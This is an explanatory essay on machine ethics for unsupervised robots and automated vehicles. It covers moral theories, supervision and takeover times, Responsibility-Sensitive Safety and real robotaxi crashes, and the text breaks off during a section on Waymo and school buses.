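# Moral decision-making by unsupervised robots, with the automated vehicle as test case

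## Robots that act without supervision, and what makes a choice moral

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that treat people acceptably when nobody is directing them. Its best-known case is the automated vehicle, whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads, so that no human has to be ready to intervene at once. Suppose such a vehicle comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry travels alongside in the next lane. Passing the cyclist with a wide gap brings the vehicle closer to the lorry and puts more of the danger on its own passengers, while keeping well away from the lorry puts more of it on the cyclist. The vehicle can also drop back and wait, which delays the passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Usually none of these choices leads to a crash, but the software has still decided how much danger each person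 bears without asking any of them.

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) argues that any activity that moves risk from one person to another involves ethics, so choosing to cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room is an ethical decision. By this broad test, human drivers make ethical decisions constantly, mostly without noticing, but in an automated vehicle no driver oversees the choice.

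### Autonomy and supervision

Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines* that computer scientists commonly use "autonomy" to mean a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings "independently of real-time human input". A vehicle that can drive many routes and respond to what it meets on them is autonomous in this modest sense, but a robot steered by remote control is not, nor is one that can only repeat a single programmed route. An unsupervised system, then, is a machine that selects and carries out actions without real-time human input or approval.

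Whether a machine is unsupervised depends on the arrangements around it as well as on its software. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, reports that Google's early self-driving cars had covered more than 435,000 miles of public road by April 2013, but with test drivers on board to step in before anything hazardous happened. A robot designed to be supervised can also lose its supervision. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller that would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must either break its instruction or leave the patient to suffer.

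Software can choose between a risk to the cyclist and a risk to the passengers without having free will. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, compares this to chess. A chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, but it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. The comparison is limited because chess has an agreed way of winning and ethics does not. Moor also thinks the computer's lack of common-sense knowledge is probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, goes further and argues that some robots can be real moral agents without being persons. His first requirement is that the robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators.

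### When a machine's choice is morally salient

A choice matters morally when it affects someone's interests and more than one action is possible. A vehicle that has lost both brakes and steering may well hurt somebody, but its software has no choice to make. Waiting counts as an action, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a decision not to act also has a moral side. The choice is the machine's when no person will review it before the machine acts.

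Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, because designers cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a robot. In one of his examples, a warehouse worker dashes close to a delivery robot. The robot's obstacle avoidance, a safety feature, makes it stop dead, and the worker runs into it and gets hurt.

In *Robot Be Good* (2010), Anderson and Anderson describe programming Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medication and to e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor, when a refusal becomes serious. The patient is a competent adult, so nagging or reporting too early overrides the patient's own decision, but keeping quiet may let the patient come to harm. The doctor enters in advance when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much good the medicine should do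 and how soon that benefit would lapse. The robot uses this information to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating three duties as time passes: to secure the benefit, to prevent the harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Reporting involves a human, but the robot decides whether to report without human review.

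The interests at stake need not be human. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles along with breadcrumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for one that spares ladybirds and other beneficial insects. Colour sensors look for red or yellow, and pattern recognition checks for the spots on the wings. Image recognition then examines the whole animal, since a dropped piece of pizza can also be red with spots. The robot uses a decision tree to determine whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. The robot has to stop for a ladybird, but a cat is too big to be sucked in and so raises no problem. Bendel notes the reasons for the branches next to them, some moral and some to do with cost or safe operation. LADYBIRD was still a design when he wrote, and a student project had been proposed to build the prototype.

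Bendel leaves open what people in general owe to insects. His vacuum cleaner is built to follow its owner's moral views, and a buyer who wants spiders gone can have a machine that makes an exception for them. This seems fair in a living room, where anyone who dislikes the rule can buy a different machine. It does not carry over to the road, where how a car behaves also affects cyclists who had no part in choosing it.

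### How a vehicle chooses a path

Automated vehicles differ in how much supervision their makers require from the driver. Goodall describes these differences with the scale that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used when he was writing. At Level 0, the driver controls everything, and at Level 1, the vehicle automates one or more separate functions. At Level 2, at least two automated functions work together, such as holding a speed and holding a lane, and the driver may have to take over with no notice. A Level 3 vehicle takes full control in some situations and gives the driver a reasonable time to take it back. A Level 4 vehicle handles the entire trip. Goodall is mainly concerned with Levels 3 and 4, where the driver can stop watching the road.

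At those levels a motion planner makes the choices. This software generates possible paths for the vehicle, scores them and picks one, many times a second. For each path it must estimate, using uncertain information, what could happen, how likely each outcome is and how reliable the estimate is, given the quality of the sensor data. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a vehicle that must decide whether to change lanes. It has detected a pedestrian on the pavement with 90 per cent confidence, and it estimates a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear.

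Sensors and statistics can supply these percentages, but not how to weigh an injured pedestrian against a collision with the car in the blind spot. Without that weighting, the planner cannot rank the paths. The cyclist and the lorry raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A path slightly closer to the lorry lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist and raises the chance of hitting the lorry, so which path scores best depends on how heavily somebody has decided to weigh each kind of crash.

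### Results, rules and the trolley problem

Moral philosophy has two main approaches to those weights. Consequentialism, of which utilitarianism is the familiar version, judges an action by its results. The right action is the one that produces the most well-being or, for a machine acting under uncertainty, the best expected result. Deontology judges an action by whether it follows duties or rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate both with a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man being harassed by a group of teenagers. The consequentialist approves because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' amusement, and the deontologist approves because people have a duty to help those in distress. A third tradition, virtue ethics, would praise her courage and benevolence, but builders of ethical machines have seldom used it, partly because it is hard to say what character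 a machine has.

The theories agree about the subway case but can easily disagree about the cyclist. A purely consequentialist planner would narrow the gap to the cyclist whenever that lowered total expected harm. A deontological planner might treat a minimum gap as a constraint, a limit it may not cross however good the result would be.

Maximising a quantity and following rules are both awkward to program. Computers are good at maximising a quantity, but somebody has to define it first. Rules can cause problems when a machine applies them literally, even though they look simpler. Isaac Asimov's first fictional law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Goodall observes that a vehicle following this law literally might refuse to brake before a collision, because braking would give its occupants whiplash.

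The trolley problem is a thought experiment that sets the two ways of thinking against each other. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later elaborated it. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. Many people find it permissible to pull the switch but wrong to push a large man in front of the tram to stop it, although one person dies and five live in either case. They evidently care about something besides the number of deaths, and philosophers alter the story to find out what. For example, the switch might instead open a trapdoor under the man. If people accept that version, physical contact may be what troubled them about the push.

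In the road version of the trolley problem, the software takes the bystander's place. A child runs out in front of a tunnel and the car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. Imagined crashes like this one, called dilemma cases, present a single decision with known outcomes. A motion planner almost never faces such a decision, which is one reason Goodall wants the study of automated vehicles to start from the trolley problem and then move beyond it.

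### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, and the early history

A vehicle may leave a cyclist enough room because an engineer fixed the width in advance, or because its software compared the cyclist's risk with the passengers'. A bystander would see no difference. Most writers distinguish the two cases using the classification in Moor (2006), *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because of its design, without representing any moral principle, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to choose, as Nao does within its single task. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness,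 intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is not always clear. Formosa and Ryan describe a vehicle that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because this will maximise total happiness and maximising happiness is right. They class it as a crude explicit ethical agent and think somebody could probably build it now. But an engineer could write the same count as an ordinary safety rule, without referring to happiness, and the vehicle would behave in the same way. Formosa and Ryan accept that there will be marginal cases. LADYBIRD looks like one, since its decision tree contains questions about animals while the moral reasons are in notes for the developer.

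Tolmeijer and colleagues object instead that Moor never defines a moral agent and that an autopilot may not be an agent at all. They prefer the term "ethical machine". The usual term remains "artificial moral agent", which Formosa and Ryan reserve for explicit and full ethical agents. They focus on explicit agents, which don't need consciousness, though whether even these should be built is disputed. Moor's scheme is still discussed, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether it can still be useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

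Moor's article appeared in a special issue of the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in the summer of 2006, together with *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) by Allen, Wallach and Smit. J. Storrs Hall had introduced the expression "machine ethics" only in 2000, and the first international symposium on the subject took place in 2005. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, then argued that machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly, and showed that in a limited domain a program could extract such a principle from examples of correct judgements. The domain was a single dilemma, whether a health-care worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, with eighteen possible cases. The program learned from four of them and gave the answer that ethicists agree on in the other fourteen.

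Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, usually dated 2009, popularised a distinction between three ways of building machines that make moral decisions. In a top-down design, programmers write a moral theory into the code; in a bottom-up design, the machine generalises from many particular cases; and a hybrid does some of each. Wallach and Allen thought the hybrid was the most promising. Progress was slow, and in 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues could find only 48 ethical machines that anyone had built or described in enough detail to build.

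Road vehicles came into this literature late. Goodall wrote in 2014 that most research on moral machines had concerned military uses or general machine intelligence, and that he knew of no published work on how a highly automated vehicle should crash. His papers that year applied the methods of machine ethics to road vehicles. In one of them, *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, he asks whether a vehicle should accept a little danger to its occupants if that would reduce the danger to others on the road by at least as much.

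Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. A bedside robot can follow this rule because it can e-mail a doctor and wait for a reply. The rule is harder to apply to an automated vehicle. A vehicle passing a cyclist at speed has no time to wait for a reply, and slowing down to wait is already a choice about who bears the risk.

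## Why the decision falls to the vehicle

Goodall reasons that driving at any useful speed carries risk, and that some crashes will happen however good the software is. A human can rarely take over soon enough to influence an imminent crash, so what the vehicle does depends on its software, and therefore on the people who wrote it. The industry has put serious work into two possible ways around this, finding a human who can step in and building a vehicle that never has to choose between bad outcomes.

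### Speed and stopping distance

Goodall begins by noting that a passenger car at 100 km/h takes about three seconds to stop, and a loaded articulated lorry about eight. To be completely safe, a vehicle would have to predict correctly what everyone around it will do during that time, which it can't do on an ordinary road.

The same difficulty arises at town speeds. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead of an automated vehicle, in a street too narrow for swerving. The vehicle needs 0.2 seconds to detect her and start braking, and then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking. If v is its speed, t the delay and b the braking rate, the distance it needs to stop is

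d = vt + v²/2b

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the vehicle covers 1.7 metres during the delay and 5.0 metres while braking, so it stops after about 6.6 metres. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it would need 16.6 metres to stop. It travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act, and braking over the remaining 7.2 metres slows it only to 9.6 m/s, so it hits her at about 35 km/h.

Faster electronics would help but could not prevent the collision. Even with no delay, the vehicle would hit her at about 26 km/h. It can stop in time only from about 38 km/h or less, so the choice to drive at 50 km/h rather than 30, made before she appeared, had already made the collision unavoidable. Driving at 30 would have added 48 seconds to every kilometre for the passengers and for anyone stuck behind them.

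### Handing control back to the driver

Vehicles at Levels 2 and 3 still rely on a person in the driver's seat to take over when necessary, but that person may not have time to make the ethical decision. In the example at 50 km/h, the vehicle reaches the pedestrian in 0.72 seconds if nobody brakes, so a driver could help only if they were already watching the road with a foot near the pedal.

Early research suggested that drivers of automated vehicles wouldn't keep watching the road. Goodall describes an experiment on an empty test track with cars that could keep their lane automatically. Drivers looked away from the road and took up other tasks much more often when the automation was on, and a quarter of them read. Measures against distraction reduced this behaviour somewhat. The share who read is probably a poor guide to behaviour on a busy motorway, because an empty track gives people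 little reason to pay attention. However, the drivers knew a researcher was observing them, which may have made them more attentive than they would have been alone.

Other researchers measured how quickly a distracted driver can take back control. In these experiments the car drives itself, usually in a simulator, until it sounds an alarm for a situation ahead that it can't handle. The time between the alarm and that situation is called the time budget. In an early study from 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h a budget of either five or seven seconds. Drivers responded after 2.1 seconds on average with the shorter budget and 2.9 with the longer one, but even with seven seconds they had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

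Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles on the subject. They count takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis they report found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeover cases, with individual study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from the data in another analysis, which covered 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. They warn that results from simulators and real cars can differ substantially.

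Most people respond within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer. These slower drivers matter most for safety, and a time budget based on the average is too short for them. Drivers also respond more slowly in dense traffic, where a mistake is more likely to involve somebody else. In one experiment, younger drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

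Seven seconds is a common time budget in this research, but Liang and colleagues think it may be too short. They compared the budgets that various studies recommended with the time drivers had taken to respond. Drivers first responded after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left an average of six seconds after that, for a total of almost nine seconds, or 240 metres at 100 km/h. Goodall had arrived at a similar figure from American highway design guidelines, which allow a driver 200 to 400 metres at that speed, or 7 to 14 seconds, to notice and react to an unusual situation. He estimated the range of radar at the time as nine seconds. He concedes that the guidelines are meant for complicated situations, such as approaching a toll booth, and are at the upper end of what drivers need.

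A vehicle can't solve the problem just by sounding the alarm earlier. Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve as drivers get more time, up to a point, and then get worse, partly because drivers mistake a very early alarm for a false one. Earlier warnings would also produce many false alarms. Goodall describes a "flying pass", in which a driver speeds towards a stationary queue and switches into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Researchers who recorded ordinary driving often couldn't distinguish this from a near crash using their instruments, so they had to check video of the driver's face to see whether the driver looked alarmed. Drivers whose cars react to every flying pass will learn to ignore the warnings.

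Takeover can therefore work for problems that a vehicle detects in advance, such as roadworks, but it works badly for sudden ones. Even the average of 2.72 seconds covers only the time a driver takes to start steering or braking, not the time needed to weigh the cyclist against the lorry.

### Remote assistants

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but their operators employ people in remote centres to help when a vehicle cannot determine what to do. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people are allowed to do. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, which the lorry acts on if it can do so safely. If no reply comes, the lorry should still be safe, for example by pulling off the motorway.

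Waymo's reply describes a similar system for robotaxis. When a vehicle meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a remote agent and keeps driving. The agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, which the software can accept or reject. Answers take seconds on average, and the vehicle has usually resolved the question before one arrives. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, and they do not watch the vehicles continuously. Waymo states that the system isn't designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

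The decision falls to the vehicle because communicating with a remote agent takes too long. A signal between a Waymo vehicle and an agent takes about 150 milliseconds one way if the agent is in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. If an overseas agent received a picture of the pedestrian and instantly sent back an instruction, about half a second would pass. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would have covered 7 of the 10 metres in that time.

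Tesla goes further than Waymo and lets its operators drive a vehicle remotely as a last resort. They can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. This is useful for moving a stranded car out of the way, but the news site Electrek has counted five collisions with a remote operator in control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*.

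The companies may still be understating the human role. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complains that none of the seven would disclose how often its vehicles receive help. All of them claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a US National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

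This is a fair objection to the idea that a robotaxi decides everything alone. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, lets its agents approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal driving behaviour, and a vehicle waiting for such approval is supervised at that moment. A robotaxi can therefore be supervised at one point in a trip and unsupervised a minute later. But remote assistants take part in decisions that can wait several seconds, such as how to get around a blocked lane, and the software has to respond without them when a pedestrian steps out.

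### Deciding in advance

A human driver who saw the pedestrian at 10 metres would probably brake or swerve before thinking. If she swerved into a cyclist, most people would call it a terrible accident rather than a decision to endanger the cyclist. An automated vehicle might make the same movement, but Goodall points out that its choice would follow from logic a programmer developed months or years earlier.

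This takes away the excuse that people normally allow a driver. They forgive a reflex because the driver had no chance to consider the alternatives, but the engineers who decide when a vehicle may swerve do have that chance. They can run simulations, consult others and change their minds before the next release. Waymo, for instance, says that with every software release it tests whether the vehicle refuses unsafe suggestions from remote assistants. A company that never examines a foreseeable situation can't use the excuse either, because it had time to do so.

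Software also repeats the same response in every vehicle of the fleet that meets the same situation, whereas a driver's swerve happens once. If the software slightly favours passengers over cyclists, cyclists as a group are worse off for as long as it stays in use. Choosing the response is therefore closer to setting a public policy than to an individual act, and the people affected can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it.

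The programmer does not know who the pedestrian or the cyclist will be, so in one respect she is less like someone choosing a victim than the driver is. She is more like a highway engineer who decides how far apart to put pedestrian crossings, knowing that some people will die between them. Treating every death that follows from her code as a killing she planned would be a mistake, but we can ask whether she set the risks fairly, given what she knew.

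Some driving software learns from recordings of human drivers and may contain no written rule about cyclists. People still make the choice in advance when they select the recordings, decide what the software should learn from them and approve the result for public roads. But this choice is harder to inspect than a written rule, and the people responsible may not know which situations they have decided.

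Human drivers in an emergency have a narrow field of view and little experience of their car at the limits of its handling. Goodall expects an advanced vehicle to compare many possible movements in the time available, and expects that braking while swerving, or even accelerating, will sometimes be better than braking alone. This makes the vehicle more capable than the driver of avoiding harm, and also gives it more alternatives to choose between.

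### The hope of crash-free driving

If automated vehicles never crashed, no one would need to ask how they should crash. To never crash, a vehicle would have to avoid what Fraichard and Asama call inevitable collision states, in which every possible movement ends in a collision. A robot can test each planned path and reject any that would enter such a state, for example by approaching a wall too fast to stop.

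The test is reliable for walls but not for people, because their future movements are unknown. When the pedestrian stepped out in the narrow street, the vehicle travelling at 50 km/h was already in an inevitable collision state, but a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h was not. Neither vehicle could have determined this while the parked cars hid her. Fraichard and Asama acknowledge that even perfect sensors can't guarantee safety among unpredictable obstacles. A road vehicle can only estimate how others are likely to behave and keep the probability of entering an inevitable collision state low.

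Goodall considers three scenarios to see whether any would be free of crashes. In the first, vehicles are imperfect, as they are today. Hardware can fail, software can contain bugs, and a vehicle can misperceive an object or reason badly about it.

In the second scenario, the automated vehicle is perfect but shares the road with human drivers. Goodall imagines it waiting at a traffic light with other cars on every side while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. It can't avoid being hit, though it may be able to soften the impact. Extreme caution wouldn't protect it from human drivers either, because to be certain of safety it would have to take evasive action at every flying pass or similar manoeuvre, many times a day, which would itself be dangerous.

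The last scenario has no human drivers. Perfect vehicles on a motorway could predict one another's movements and communicate by radio, but they would still meet animals, pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States in 2000, there were 256,000 crashes involving wildlife, 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists. Goodall doubts that this scenario is likely or will come soon, since replacing 90 per cent of American vehicles would take 30 years even if every new one were fully automated.

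The crash numbers come from cars with human drivers, and perfect vehicles would avoid many of these collisions. Goodall's argument requires only that some would remain. Waymo reports that its cars still had some crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million driverless miles, though 90 per cent fewer than human drivers had in the same areas.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The strongest engineering reply to Goodall is to promise only that a vehicle will never cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out a model of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They work for Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They agree that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee its own safety, and that it could rule out this situation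 only by staying in the car park.

They want a mathematical proof because test driving can't establish the level of safety they think the public will demand. They estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. At an average of 30 mph, testing for one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after changing the software. Even then, a vehicle that causes one fatality per billion hours could easily complete the test without one.

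RSS gives a precise form to the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model has five rules. A vehicle must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when others fail to yield, and it must be careful where visibility is limited. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

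The first rule requires a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate it from a worst case in which the front vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The following vehicle keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes until it stops. The minimum gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following vehicle, u the speed of the front vehicle and t the response time. The letter a stands for the most the follower might accelerate during that time, b for the least it will brake afterwards and B for the hardest the front vehicle will brake. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front vehicle travels while stopping. If the front vehicle is stationary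 and the follower doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance used for the pedestrian.

Once the gap falls below d, the following vehicle must, after its response time, brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. This is enough to prove that it never hits the vehicle in front. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and at the moment the gap becomes unsafe there is still just enough room to stop. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to sideways movement and conclude that if everyone on the road followed the rules, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the part about following distance with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

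The calculation is also practical, because a vehicle works out the limit that each nearby vehicle places on its movement and applies the strictest, so it needn't consider every combination of what the others might do. In moral theory, RSS would be called a set of constraints. A planner that follows it is not allowed to take a smaller gap even if the passengers are in a hurry.

But the proof holds only if other people behave as the formula assumes, and somebody has to choose those assumptions in advance. The clearest case is B, because the following vehicle can't determine how hard the vehicle in front is able to brake. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and b is 5 m/s². If the front vehicle will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the safe gap is 33 metres. The gap rises to 49 metres at 8 m/s² and 58 metres at 10 m/s². If the follower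 must allow for an instant stop, it is 97 metres.

A larger gap protects the passengers against rarer, harder braking by the driver in front, but takes up more road and slows everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values. A driver who brakes harder than B may get hit from behind, yet under the model the following vehicle would have behaved properly. Choosing B therefore means deciding how much danger is acceptable and when the follower stops being responsible for it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

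The model calculates the sideways gap in the same way, by assuming a limit on how sharply two vehicles might move towards each other. For a cyclist, it would need an assumption about how far she might swerve to avoid a pothole. The rule about limited visibility requires an assumption about pedestrians hidden behind parked cars. If the vehicle must allow for someone stepping out 10 metres ahead, it can't drive through the narrow street faster than about 38 km/h, and it must go slower still if that distance is 5 metres.

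RSS also offers little guidance on a crash that someone else has made unavoidable. A vehicle must take evasive action if another road user behaves improperly, but only if it can do so within its limits towards everybody else. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of the vehicle and the only escape is to scrape the lorry in the next lane. The rules don't require this and would normally forbid it, even if the lorry driver would be unhurt and the cyclist might die. They don't take into account how badly anyone would be injured. In effect, the vehicle may not transfer danger to a third party, a recognisable moral position that a consequentialist would reject. Goodall replies to such arguments that avoiding blame is not the same as behaving ethically, and that a vehicle should also protect people who are at fault.

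Most of the time nobody has fallen and every required gap is available. A vehicle overtaking the cyclist can then choose among several positions in its lane that all satisfy the formula. These positions differ in how much danger they pose to the cyclist, the passengers and the lorry driver, but RSS does not rank them.

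## Moral choices in ordinary driving

For years, the problem of choosing among several permitted positions beside a cyclist got far less attention than dramatic dilemmas such as the child in front of the tunnel. Some philosophers and engineers think this was a mistake, arguing that such dilemmas are too rare and too artificial to show how an automated vehicle should drive.

### The dispute over dilemma cases

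Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, object to the trolley comparison because many people decide together how a vehicle will respond, in advance and on the basis of probabilities, whereas the bystander at the switch decides alone and knows the outcome. The trolley story also leaves out who would be legally or morally responsible for the death, which a manufacturer can't ignore. The point about probabilities matters most for ordinary driving. Whether a vehicle may raise a cyclist's chance of injury by one in a million to lower that of its two passengers is a very different question from whether it may kill her to save them.

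Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the premises of a dilemma case are hard to satisfy together. The collision has to be unavoidable, yet the vehicle must have enough control left to choose whom it hits, and a vehicle with that much control could usually have stopped. This makes such cases rare but not impossible. On a slightly wider street, the vehicle that could not stop for the pedestrian at 50 km/h might still have been able to swerve into somebody else. Himmelreich's other objection, which seems more serious for the method, is that a dilemma case asks each reader for a personal moral verdict, when people who disagree about morality have to share the same roads and need a political way to settle the matter.

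In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and colleagues say they think dilemma cases have little use for the people who build or regulate vehicles. They would rather extend the ordinary driving test to check whether a vehicle shows common sense in unfamiliar situations. Crash records give them some support. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County so far that year. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of them, and a stationary car that is hit from behind doesn't face a choice about whom to harm.

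Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that dilemma cases can help us work out which moral principles are sound, even if nobody expects them to happen on the road. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the planner should give passengers extra weight because they paid for the ride. On a real road, the passengers also have airbags, the cyclist may have no lights, and all the probabilities are uncertain, so a judgement about what the vehicle should do could rest on any of these factors. A dilemma case removes them, so that either one passenger or one cyclist will die, neither is at fault, and the only difference is who paid for the ride. Someone who sees no reason to favour the passenger in this case can hardly cite the fare as a reason to favour passengers in ordinary traffic.

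Principles drawn from dilemmas in which someone is certain to die may not hold for small risks of death. Many people who would refuse to push a man in front of a tram to save others would approve a new bridge, although they know that building work sometimes kills. A judgement about a dilemma therefore needs further argument before it can be used to decide how much room an automated vehicle should leave when passing other road users.

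The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Himmelreich's examples are a pedestrian crossing with a poor view, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a busy junction. In each, the vehicle's speed, its distance from other people, and its rules for yielding and stopping already shift risk from one person to another. Keeling can accept this, since he claims only that imagined crashes help to find the principles for distributing risk well.

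Four cases from public roads show how much such settings matter. In each, the vehicle may have misperceived the road, which is a failure of perception, or its software may not have worked as its designers intended, which is a failure of engineering. In a failure of values, by contrast, the software works as intended, but its designers have given somebody's safety too little weight.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

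On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The software was driving, with a test operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

The vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was more than enough time to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep walking into the vehicle's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

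The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking so that the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over. The pause protected everyone from sudden stops for things that weren't there. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the software would only slow the vehicle gently and sound an alarm. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds instead of a full second would have reduced the impact speed to about 25 mph.

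The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and its supervision of operators. The misclassification was a failure of perception that stemmed from the assumption that pedestrians use crossings. Crossing elsewhere may be illegal, but it is common, and the design gave people who do it less protection than others.

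The pause seems to need a different explanation, because it worked as Uber intended. It gave a smoother ride and fewer false alarms, but it put anyone who really was in front of the vehicle at greater risk. That trade-off might have been reasonable with an alert operator, but Uber had done too little to keep the operator alert. The rule about unavoidable collisions was harder to defend, because a slower impact is less likely to kill. Uber later removed the pause and changed the software to brake even when braking could only soften the impact.

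### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

In the recall report it filed that November, Cruise explained that its collision detection software had mistaken the event for a side impact. The software then applied the car's default after certain collisions, which was to leave the traffic lane. An engineering review that Cruise's lawyers commissioned from the consultancy Exponent also found that the car had lost track of the woman before it moved off.

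Pulling over after a crash is a sensible general rule, since a car stopped in a live lane endangers the traffic behind it. The failure began with perception, and the engineers had also not prepared the system well for a person under the car. But the default involved a moral choice too. It let the car move when the system had not located the person it had just hit, which put the safety of following traffic ahead of hers. A rule that kept the car still until someone had confirmed that the ground beneath it was clear would have blocked some lanes unnecessarily, but that is a minor harm compared with such an injury. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

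### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that one set off while a student was crossing the street.

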